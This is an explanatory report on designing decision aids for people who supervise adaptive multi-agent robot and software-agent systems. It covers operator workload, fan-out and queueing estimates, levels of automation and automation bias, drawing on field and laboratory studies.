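# Designing Decision Aids for People Who Supervise Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems

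## What an operator does when supervising agents that learn

Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. Much of the early research concerned industrial plants and aircraft. Today the operator, the person in charge, may supervise a fleet of hospital delivery robots or a group of software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

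An adaptive multi-agent system is a group of agents that share a task and change their behaviour during use, through learning, updates or mutual adjustment. A decision aid is any display, alarm, recommendation or explanation that helps the operator decide where to look or what to do. Decision aids are difficult to design because reading them takes up some of the operator's limited time.

### An hour with four robots

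In September 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Subterranean Challenge at the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Teams sent robots into an unknown course of tunnels, caves and urban spaces where the organisers had hidden 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. A team earned one point for each object it identified correctly and whose position it reported to within five metres. Only one person per team could interact with the robots during the run.

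*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a timeline of the 60-minute run that took Team MARBLE to third place with two legged and two wheeled robots. After launching them, the supervisor took manual control five times for a total of about 18 minutes, averaging 217 seconds each time. Early on, the supervisor steered the legged robot D02 through a narrow cave corridor, which led to two finds. At 21:54, the other legged robot, D01, needed help because its planner could not handle dense fog. The supervisor drove it by video for ten minutes and then let it explore alone again, and six more finds followed. Those two interventions account for eight of the team's 18 points.

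At 39:24, the supervisor tried to walk D02 down a flight of stairs. Twenty-two seconds later, D01 slipped on a slick rock and fell, which ended its mission. The supervisor spent another three minutes on D02 but failed because the radio link kept dropping. Closer supervision might not have saved D01, and the team's remedy for next time is a robot that can right itself. But the robots also passed near six objects that nobody reported. The automatic detector missed all six, and the overloaded supervisor missed some too.

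### The four parts of the work

In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming happen largely before a run, and much of the learning happens afterwards. An operator supervising several agents must also choose which one to attend to next, a task that hardly exists with one machine. The work during a run therefore has four parts: monitoring, diagnosing, choosing and intervening.

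Monitoring means keeping track of what every agent is doing. Kaufmann's team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which competed in the same challenge, counted more than 30 sensors and status readings per robot. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface that ranks these readings by how critical they are and flashes red when a robot has fallen, has a low battery or needs help. This kind of aid scans the readings so that the operator can look at a robot when there is a reason to.

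When something looks odd, the operator has to diagnose it by working out whether the robot is stuck or just slow, and whether it will recover unaided. An aid can help by bringing the evidence together. In the older version of the same interface, reviewing one reported find took about 90 seconds, because the operator had to zoom into images, check coordinates in a separate program and type in corrections by hand. The team redesigned the review around a target of 15 seconds. It then used the time saved to lower the detector's threshold, so that the operator could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. That may well have been the right choice for a search, but it did not reduce the operator's workload.

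The operator chooses which agent to attend to, whether to intervene and how. An aid can propose an order of work, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's automated planner, Copilot, did for the roughly 60 tasks needed to set up and deploy four robots. With its first version, the operator no longer had to memorise the sequence, but had to complete so many manual steps and confirmations that the team rebuilt it to "reduce and not just shift workload", as Kaufmann and colleagues put it.

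Intervention is any action that changes what one or more agents do. It ranges from driving a robot by hand to just marking a region for the robots to explore first. An aid can help the operator intervene faster, for instance by bringing up the robot in trouble with a single click, and can make it safe to return the robot to autonomy afterward.

How much the operator's work helps depends on the conditions. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran 16 real search missions, some with an operator and some without. Teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events, but they were slower to respond to information from the robots. The two arrangements scored about the same in routine conditions, and the operator's advantage came when conditions were not routine.

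### What the operator has to know

To intervene well, the operator needs a mental model, an idea of how the agents behave that is good enough to predict and correct them. It need not describe the software. For a person taking advice from a single AI system, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, reduce this model to a function that marks each possible input by whether the person trusts the system on it. An operator of robots needs more than that, including some idea of what a robot will do next. Two of the MARBLE supervisor's five interventions, which took 45 seconds in total, were to stop robots leaving the course, although the planner treated the area outside as already explored and so was set up to avoid sending them there.

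Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined it in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* sets out its three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them. In the fog example, that would mean seeing that the robot's view had gone grey, understanding that its planner could not handle the fog and expecting the robot to explore normally on the far side. An operator can reach the first level and stop there, because accurate readings on a screen guarantee little beyond perception.

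Both kinds of knowledge are hard to observe from outside. Sheridan called the art of inferring people's mental models "still very primitive". Trust is not a substitute measure. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, operators reported more trust in the robots after watching them work alone, but did not always find their behaviour understandable, even after successful missions.

### Out of the loop

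An operator who only watches tends to lose this knowledge. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People in monitoring roles notice failures later, take in information more passively, and need time to work out what is going on before they can act.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of how this happens. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including handling abnormal cases. Because the machine now does the daily work that used to give the operator practice, the operator's manual skills and unused knowledge decay. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

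The operator also lacks an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over has to make decisions with minimal information. Monitoring is also hard, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Bainbridge called it perhaps "the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

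In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley later named this pattern the "automation conundrum". As systems become more autonomous and reliable, their operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to language-model agents, whose users approve so many requests that they stop attending to what they approve. Their position paper describes the evidence that the irony applies to AI agents as still emerging.

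Some of these findings apply to robot fleets better than others. The half-hour limit applies to sources on which hardly anything happens, which was not the MARBLE supervisor's situation. Bainbridge also acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice. The need to rebuild a picture of the situation does apply to fleets, and having several agents probably makes it worse, because an operator can be overloaded and out of the loop at the same time, busy with one robot's problem and unaware of what the other three are doing.

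### What several agents add

The most obvious added demand is that the agents compete for the operator's attention. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), another field report from the DARPA challenge, records that the supervisor's workload "increased substantially" as the fleet grew in size and complexity. Team MARBLE deployed only four robots, partly for this reason. A designer therefore has to estimate early how many agents one operator can supervise effectively, a number known as fan-out.

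The way an agent looks or moves can also draw the operator's attention away from other agents. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, imagine a hospital fleet in which one robot is doing something risky, and suggest that the others should then avoid drawing the operator's eye. They consider the robots' behaviour part of the interface, so a designer may need to change how a robot moves as well as how the screen shows it.

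Other faults arise between agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes three software agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid on its own, but the plans may conflict when combined because they assume different timelines and different positions for the same forces. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts while coordinating with each other, but the automated coordinator has removed those exchanges. An error can also pass from agent to agent and seem more authoritative each time. An operator who inspects the agents one by one, however carefully, could miss both kinds of fault.

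### What adaptation adds

Team MARBLE made very few changes to its robots between the preliminary runs and the final, and full-scale rehearsals had prepared the supervisor for how the robots interact and fail. Such preparation is less useful when agents learn, because the operator's knowledge of them goes out of date.

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect in a simple game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning which objects the system got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the system's accuracy to 85%. The teams of workers and AI did better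 when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they did worse than with no update because the workers had to relearn which objects the system got wrong.

Ordinary retraining can cause this kind of disruption. The same researchers trained a model on 200 cases, and then on 5,000, to predict deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved its predictions overall, but the new version was right on only 40% of the cases the old one had got right.

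The game was easier than most supervision because players saw the result of every decision and the system changed only once. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that performance recovers as people learn the new version, and that the danger is greatest just after an update and during the relearning. If several agents keep changing, the operator may never get past that period. Operators also may not notice that they are in it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

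Changes in behaviour are also ambiguous. A planning agent that reorders its priorities may have received new intelligence or may have misread the commander's intent, and Richard and colleagues point out that the output looks the same either way. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in process plants, where automatic control could compensate for a fault and so hide it until the trend was past controlling. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Agents that adjust to one another could plausibly compensate for a failing agent and hide the failure until the group can no longer cope.

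### What effective supervision requires

Richard and colleagues draw on the human factors literature to set out the conditions for effective supervision. The operator needs a usable mental model of the system's current state, its likely next actions and the limits of its performance. The operator also needs situation awareness, the authority to intervene and enough time to act before harm follows. They add that the number of agents must be manageable, since oversight gets worse when one person must watch many under time pressure.

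These conditions are a useful checklist, but they have no thresholds, and the researchers do not settle how to measure them in agents that change during deployment. Formal authority is also not enough. The MARBLE supervisor was authorized to steer D02 down the stairs but lacked a steady connection.

An aid can support most of these conditions, but it can also interfere with them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, holds that with autonomous agents, the central concern of oversight shifts from giving commands to allocating attention. A designer who accepts this faces three questions.

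- **What should the aid do?** It might show the agents' state, raise an alarm, point to one agent or recommend an action. Bainbridge warned that people following advice react more slowly than people working from their own plan, and get no practice in thinking. She also cited an experiment in which computer aiding made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer as well.
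- **How much understanding is worth the time it takes?** Showing more of an agent's goals and reasons, which researchers call transparency, tends to improve situation awareness, but some designs add to the mental effort. Every minute spent understanding one agent is a minute in which the others run unwatched.
- **How can anyone tell whether attention moved well?** Ten minutes in the fog brought Team MARBLE six points, and the score cannot show what those minutes would have brought elsewhere. Eye tracking records where an operator looked but, as Zhou and colleagues note, cannot by itself establish why. A proper test needs somebody who knows beforehand which agent will need the operator, and when.

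## Estimate how many agents one person can supervise

Before building an aid, a designer can measure three quantities to work out how the operator spends time and which part of that time limits the size of the group. Neglect time is how long an agent can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring an agent back to that level. Switching time is how long the operator takes to choose the next agent and turn to it.

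### The basic estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with the share of the operator's time that a single robot takes up. Suppose a robot needs 20 seconds of attention and then works well alone for 60 seconds. It occupies the operator for 20 seconds out of every 80, a quarter of the time, so four such robots would keep the operator fully busy. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

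fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Here that gives 60 / 20 + 1 = 4, with three robots running while the operator deals with the fourth. If the operator also needs 10 seconds to pick the next robot and understand its situation, each interaction takes 30 seconds, and the estimate drops to 60 / 30 + 1 = 3.

The estimate depends on how the designer measures interaction time and neglect time. Interaction time has to include everything an agent needs from the operator, such as checking its reports. Team MARBLE's supervisor drove robots by hand for only about 18 of 60 minutes but was still overloaded. Neglect time depends on the level of performance the designer accepts, and a lower standard raises fan-out without improving anything. Slowing a robot down has the same effect, because it takes longer to reach a point where it gets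 stuck. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, cutting one type of simulated robot to a fifth of its fastest speed raised the number that people kept moving through mazes from 1.6 to 4.4. A designer should therefore consider fan-out together with a measure of how well the task went.

### Why agents wait

The formula describes a perfect schedule, in which each agent needs help at the moment the operator becomes free. In practice two agents need help at once, or one stops and nobody notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish three kinds of waiting. An agent waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what to do. It waits in a queue while the operator serves another agent. And it waits because the operator has not realised that it needs help. They count the wait during the interaction as part of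 interaction time and add the other two to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 30 seconds on average, on top of the 30 seconds for switching and interaction, the estimate falls from 3 to 2.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones that attacked ground targets on a timetable. Each person worked through two half-hour sessions, a calmer one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and a busier one with 13. The average wait was 82 seconds during interactions, 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including the waits lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four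 displays the person used. The 36% drop came with the most automated display, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Only three people used each display, so the experiment is weak evidence about which display is best. It is better evidence about drones waiting unnoticed, though it may understate the problem because the researchers counted a wait as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else. This leaves out any drone the operator overlooked while busy with another.

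Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula gives the number of robots that would keep an operator busy 100% of the time. With switching included, each robot in the example takes a third of the operator's time, so a 70% limit allows two robots.

### Which term an aid can change

Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of an interaction into choosing a robot, regaining the context, planning what to do and expressing the plan as commands. They suspect that regaining context limits fan-out most, regardless of the robots' abilities. An aid could save time in any of these four steps or in the two kinds of waiting outside the interaction.

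| Where the time goes | Term | What could shorten it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next agent | Switching time | A pointer to the agent with the greatest need | A poor ranking may be worse than taking agents in turn |
| Regaining context | Switching time | A display that keeps each agent's surroundings and history in view | More to read |
| Planning | Interaction time | A suggested route or action | A bad suggestion distracts the operator |
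| Giving the command | Interaction time | Commands that name a place or goal | The agent misreads the goal |
| Waiting in the queue | Waiting time | A better order of service, or fewer agents | Some agents wait much longer |
| Waiting unnoticed | Waiting time | An alarm | False alarms |

The formula adds switching, interaction and waiting times, so saving a second has the same effect on the estimate whichever of them the aid shortens. The longest times leave the most room for savings. In the example with 30 seconds of waiting, the estimate is 2. A faster way of entering commands might save five seconds and raise it to 2.1, while an alarm that removed 20 seconds of unnoticed waiting would raise it to 2.5.

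Some direct evidence supports the alarm. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while doing arithmetic problems. People took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stopped robot when it could follow a series of waypoints by itself than when they steered it directly. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

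An aid aimed at the wrong term can make things worse. Cummings and Mitchell tested a display that highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Their drones spent as long in the queue as those of people who had only a text table.

Neglect time depends mostly on how capable the agent is. An aid can lengthen it by showing the operator what the agent can safely do alone, since Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner and set it more cautious goals. But reading the aid takes time. In the three-robot example, an explanation that added 10 seconds to every interaction would have to add 20 seconds of neglect time to keep the estimate at 3.

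### Testing the estimate in a simulated rescue

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports a direct test of team size in a search-and-rescue simulation called RESCU. Sixteen participants each ran eight-minute missions with two, four, six and eight robots. The robots had to fetch 22 objects from a building that the operator could see only as the robots explored it. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, which stood in for searching a video image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

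Scores were highest with four to six robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost kept rising with team size. Operators with eight robots could have matched the six-robot score by leaving two idle, but only three operators did so. On average, operators sent more than six of the eight robots into the building within the first minute. In the last minute they were rushing robots out empty-handed, and some robots didn't get out in time. The drop in performance therefore came partly from how people used the extra robots. This suggests that an interface should make it easy to leave an agent idle, and should perhaps recommend doing so.

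An earlier study of 12 people with a very similar task allows a check on the formula. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, logged these average times, in seconds, with switching counted as part of the interaction:

| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 22 | 9 |
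| 4 | 17 | 37 | 27 |
| 6 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 8 | 16 | 52 | 68 |

Here too, the best teams had between four and six robots. The basic formula gave less than 2.5 when the researchers used the times from two-robot teams and 4.3 when they used those from eight-robot teams. With waiting included, the logged times give less than 2 for every team size. This estimate is supposed to be an upper limit, but it is well below the number of robots people used effectively.

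The explanation is probably that the formula only limits how many agents an operator can keep above the acceptable level all the time, and a fifth robot that spends part of the mission waiting can still bring out an object. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, argues from simulations that when task lengths vary, the basic formula gives a lower bound on the largest team a person can manage. People also change how they work. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, operators whose three robots needed too much steering stopped assigning each robot to a goal. They spread the robots out and used whichever was nearest, and finished sooner than the model had predicted.

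By contrast, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common formulas overestimated the fan-out that people achieved. The exact estimate therefore deserves little trust, but it can show which term dominates and rule out a plan for 20 agents when the estimate is three. To settle the team size, a designer has to run the task with several sizes and see where the score stops rising.

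### When the agents change

Neglect time is specific to the agent, the task and the operator. Olsen and Wood gave people the same path-planning robots in two sets of mazes. When obstacles filled 22% of the maze instead of 35%, the time a robot stayed active after a command rose from 14 to 24 seconds, and the number of robots people kept active rose from 5.1 to 9.1. A change in the agent's own behaviour can presumably also alter neglect time and team size. In the three-robot example, an update that cut neglect time from 60 to 40 seconds would lower the estimate from 3 to 2.3, making the team too large for one person to supervise.

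The operator's expectations change more slowly than the software. Perkins and colleagues split neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can, and found that fan-out falls further below its potential as the gap between the two grows. If an update makes an agent worse, the operator may leave it alone too long, and it will wait unnoticed. The operator may also keep returning too early to an agent that an update has improved, and so gain no capacity.

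Logs can show these shifts if the designer reads them carefully. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, record at each moment which vehicle the operator is serving and what state every vehicle is in, then extract each period of interaction, neglect and switching. But a period of neglect ends in the log when the operator comes back, even if the vehicle could have run longer. That helps explain why logged neglect time in the 12-person study rose from 22 to 52 seconds as teams grew, although the robots were the same.

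Crandall and colleagues suggest filling in the missing part by simulating the vehicle or by using data from longer periods that passed through similar states. A cruder correction is to divide the total unattended time by the number of times an agent fell below the acceptable level. If ten unattended periods total 400 seconds and four of them ended in such a fall, the plain average is 40 seconds and the corrected figure is 100 seconds. Operators tend to return when they see trouble coming, so the true value is probably between the two.

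A designer should start a new set of samples with each version of an agent and look at the spread as well as the average. If agents learn continuously, the designer can use a moving window of recent samples instead, though the estimate will be noisier. These methods don't work well when agents adjust to one another, because the formula and the log analysis both treat agents as independent, while helping one agent may change how long the others can run.

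### Does the formula carry over to software agents?

The reasoning about shares of attention also applies to software agents. If an agent works for 24 minutes and its result takes six minutes to check, it uses a fifth of the operator's time. The basic formula allows five such agents, and a 70% ceiling allows three. However, the terms in the formula are hard to measure.

The end of neglect time is harder to see in a software agent than in a robot that stops moving, because the agent can go wrong and still deliver something that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents ran tests and inspected the output, but missed silent defects because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. Timing how long people take to approve a result would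 therefore underestimate interaction time, since some approvals involve no adequate check. Users of a coding interface in *ParallelPilot* (2026) expected to supervise 1.44 extra agents comfortably, but such forecasts are not a substitute for measuring capacity.

The agent's accuracy is also a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work, about a third more than the other's 29.6%.

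Averages are also less informative than they are with robots. Most results may take a minute to check, while an occasional one takes hours to correct. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that AI assistance can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the wait for human attention, because the rare long jobs delay every task queued behind them.

Queueing theory gives a better estimate than fan-out when agents send requests to a person. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard formula for the average wait. For a single reviewer, the wait is the share of time the reviewer is busy divided by the reviewer's spare capacity in requests per hour. A reviewer who averages two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. At 21 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 70% of the time and the average wait is a little under five minutes. At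 27 an hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 18 minutes. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times have no extreme outliers, so the real wait may well be longer. *SARC* requires that an action count as refused if no reviewer can get to it in time.

Waiting does less harm if the agent has other work. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent waiting for an answer can continue with any steps that don't depend on it. A designer should then count as waiting only the time when the agent is blocked. Evaluators in *Relic* (2026), a study of a software organisation made up of agents, found that agents that keep working can also change the situation while the operator is still reading about it. The interface let the operator pause everything, but pausing slowed the whole group to human speed.

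## Choose between showing information and recommending actions

Once designers know which part of the work is holding the operator up, they can decide how much of it the aid should take over. For a drone running low on power, an aid could show the battery level, calculate whether the drone can get home, suggest recalling it, or recall it without asking. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid can do a little or nearly everything at each stage. The framework is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, and it starts from the observation that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

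### What each stage leaves to the operator

An aid that only gathers information leaves the operator to interpret it, decide what to do and act. The worst error such an aid can make is to miss something. If a drone's camera software fails to detect a person on the ground, the operator won't find out unless they happen to be watching the video.

An aid that also interprets data might report that the drone has 12 minutes of flight left and needs 9 to get home. The operator no longer does the arithmetic but still has to decide whether to recall the drone now. If the calculation ignores a headwind, the result looks just as trustworthy, and the operator can catch the mistake only by knowing what went into it.

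A decision aid can also go beyond showing information and recommend an action, such as recalling the drone. The operator then has to judge whether the advice is right, which can take as long as deciding from scratch. Bad advice may mislead the operator, but nothing happens until the operator acts on it.

An aid that acts by itself removes that last check. The operator then has to notice a wrong action and reverse it, or notice a missed action and take over.

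*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people take to take over from an aid. In the study, 204 students managed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half the students, the aid highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether the two would conflict. For the other half, the aid resolved conflicts itself by ordering one aircraft to climb. Both aids dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

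Students whose aid acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer than those who made their own judgements to resolve the conflicts the aid missed. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.46). The two groups resolved about the same share of these conflicts. One drawback of keeping students involved was that they intervened more often when the aircraft would have passed safely.

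*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found a wider pattern that the delay fits. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness got worse and people coped less well when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

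There are exceptions, and most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in real workplaces, accept a colleague's criticism that such models "may not be descriptive of operator behavior in complex systems". The four stages are more reliable for listing what the operator still has to do than for predicting how well the operator will do it.

### Testing recommendations and information separately

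Aids that explain their reasoning usually also make a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which part helps. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the explanation and the recommendation separately. They had 142 students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Each mission weighted these three factors differently, and conditions such as traffic could change a vehicle's scores.

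Every participant did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The researchers assigned each person to one of three displays. The first gave only the basic facts, the second added bar graphs of each vehicle's final scores, and the third also showed how the system had adjusted each score for conditions along the route. The system recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5% of missions because it had missed or miscalculated one of those conditions.

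Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%, a large effect by the usual convention (partial eta squared 0.16; the threshold is 0.14). They also cut the average time for a correct choice from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds, a medium effect (0.06). Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored only 82.5%, so participants must have rejected some of the bad ones. Imperfect advice can evidently help people who are slightly more accurate on their own than the adviser is.

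The extra information helped less consistently. Among people who had a recommendation, those who also had the graphs chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without them (d = 0.50). Without a recommendation, the graphs made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned these comparisons in advance, but a direct test of whether the graphs' benefit depended on having a recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28). The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that information improves decisions only alongside a recommendation.

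The graphs also took time to read. People who had them needed 17.8 seconds to make a correct choice, compared with 14.2 seconds for people without them (d = 0.68). People were faster with the fullest display (15.7 seconds) than with the one that showed only final scores (19.9 seconds, d = 0.80), and they rated the fullest display's workload lower. Gegoff and colleagues credit its simple symbols. It may also have saved people from reconstructing the calculation. A designer who shows a calculated result should probably also show the main steps behind it, if they fit in a few symbols.

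This was an easier setting for recommendations than most supervision. Everything relevant to the choice was on the screen, participants made one decision at a time, and, as in the game Bansal and colleagues used, they got immediate feedback.

### When advice saves no work

Advice was much less useful in an experiment where one person supervised four drones at once. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, analysed the results of 41 people who flew simulated five-minute missions. The drones photographed possible targets, and somebody had to classify each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. The drones' classifications were right about 92% of the time. Each person worked in four modes:

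| Mode | How the target got its label | Targets correct | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator chose it without help | 84.3% | 61.2 |
| Advice | The drone suggested a label and the operator entered one | 85.0% | 60.8 |
| Consent | The drone filled in a label and the operator confirmed or changed it | 89.1% | 54.0 |
| Veto | The drone filed its own label and the operator could change it later | 88.5% | 52.6 |

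Advice was no better than manual work, and participants rated it as less effective. They still had to open each picture, look at it and enter an answer, so one said "it still feels like manual". Filling in the answer beforehand did help. In the vehicle-selection task, by contrast, the hard part was weighing the numbers, and a recommendation could spare people some of that work. Before building an adviser, a designer should find out whether people spend longer making decisions or entering them.

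Consent and veto produced similar totals, but participants in veto mode left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues therefore favour consent for identifying targets. The evidence on errors is thin, because each mission contained only two wrong labels and two missed targets. The researchers also excluded six people with extreme trust or distrust scores, who might have used the advice worst. Consent also requires the operator to click for every target, which would become a bottleneck in a much larger fleet.

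### An advising agent for six search drones

Some choices are hard because their effects appear much later. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes an aid for such choices in a simulated search of a town. One operator supervises six drones that sweep the area in parallel strips while software searches their camera images for people. The software makes many mistakes, so the operator approves or rejects each possible find. The operator also frees stuck drones, reads intelligence messages and sets the drones' altitude, speed and alert thresholds for each type of area.

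To give useful advice, the agent must estimate how much each action will help by the end of the mission. Learning this directly would take very many recorded missions. Rosenfeld and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem by simulating robots that never broke down and needed no operator. Barr and colleagues thought such a simulation too unrealistic for drones, so they collected a small number of human demonstrations and generated more from them.

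They recorded people doing the task without the agent and kept the runs in which the person found at least one target. For each run, they measured the person's speed at each type of action and accuracy in judging possible finds. A simulated operator with the same speed and accuracy then repeated the mission with small variations. It kept the person's initial settings and copied later changes at about the same times, but ten minutes in, it sometimes made an extra change at random. It spent the rest of the mission answering alerts. This produced about 1,000 synthetic trajectories, each a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them.

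The researchers checked the method by generating six synthetic runs for each of ten people and grouping all the runs by similarity. Of the 60 synthetic runs, 58 fell into the same group as the real run they came from. The synthetic runs closely resembled the real ones, but the researchers did not test how well they cover situations that none of the original operators faced.

The agent also needs a way to score a situation. Targets turn up so rarely that a score based on them alone would be zero most of the time, so the researchers added other signs of progress:

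U(s) = w₀R(s) + w₁ψ₁(s) + … + wₘψₘ(s)

Here R(s) is the total reward from situation s to the end of the mission, with later rewards counting for less. Each ψ is another measure, such as the area the drones will scan, how long alerts wait, or how the number of alerts compares with what the operator can handle. The weights w set how much each measure counts. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to estimate U from the current situation. Its average error was 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 22.

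During a mission, the agent lists the actions open to the operator, predicts the situation each would produce and estimates its score. It then offers the three best actions, leaving out any with a negative estimate, and the operator can ignore the list. The agent repeats this at regular intervals and whenever a new alert arrives. To save time, it doesn't predict what the drones will scan while the operator carries out the action.

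Forty people took part, mostly computer science students or technology workers with some experience of video games. One group supplied the training demonstrations. Each person in the other group flew four 20-minute missions, two with the agent and two without, and half the group began with the agent. They found 20% more targets and covered 26.2% more of the search area with the agent than without it. Workload hardly changed, at 57.52 with the agent and 58.94 without.

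Much of the gain may have come from operators changing settings they would otherwise have left alone. They changed the search settings or an area's difficulty rating 6.75 times per mission with the agent and 2.25 times without it. Of the 6.75 changes, 4.25 followed the agent's advice, so operators made about as many changes on their own as they did without the agent.

Participants estimated that they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it. The experiment did not test these estimates, because every mission used six drones. The evidence for the larger search area is strong (p = 0.002), but the evidence for the extra targets is weaker (p = 0.04, using a one-sided test for improvement). The experiment also did not compare the agent with something simpler, such as a regular reminder to review the search settings, so it can't show how much the learned estimate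 contributed.

The position of the advice on the screen also mattered. In a pilot version it had its own tab, and operators who felt pressed by the drones' alerts often missed it. The researchers then put advice and alerts in one list, in different colours. The advice still took a few seconds to update, and operators handled many possible finds without waiting for it.

An agent like this depends on the drones behaving as they did in training. If an update made the camera software more accurate, the best alert thresholds would probably change, and advice based on the old version could become wrong without looking any different. The designer would have to generate new synthetic runs after each significant update, and might need new demonstrations if people had changed how they used the drones.

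### Automation bias

An aid can improve average results and still make people worse at handling the cases it gets wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and ignore evidence against it, even when that evidence is correct. It can lead an operator to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the aid gave no warning.

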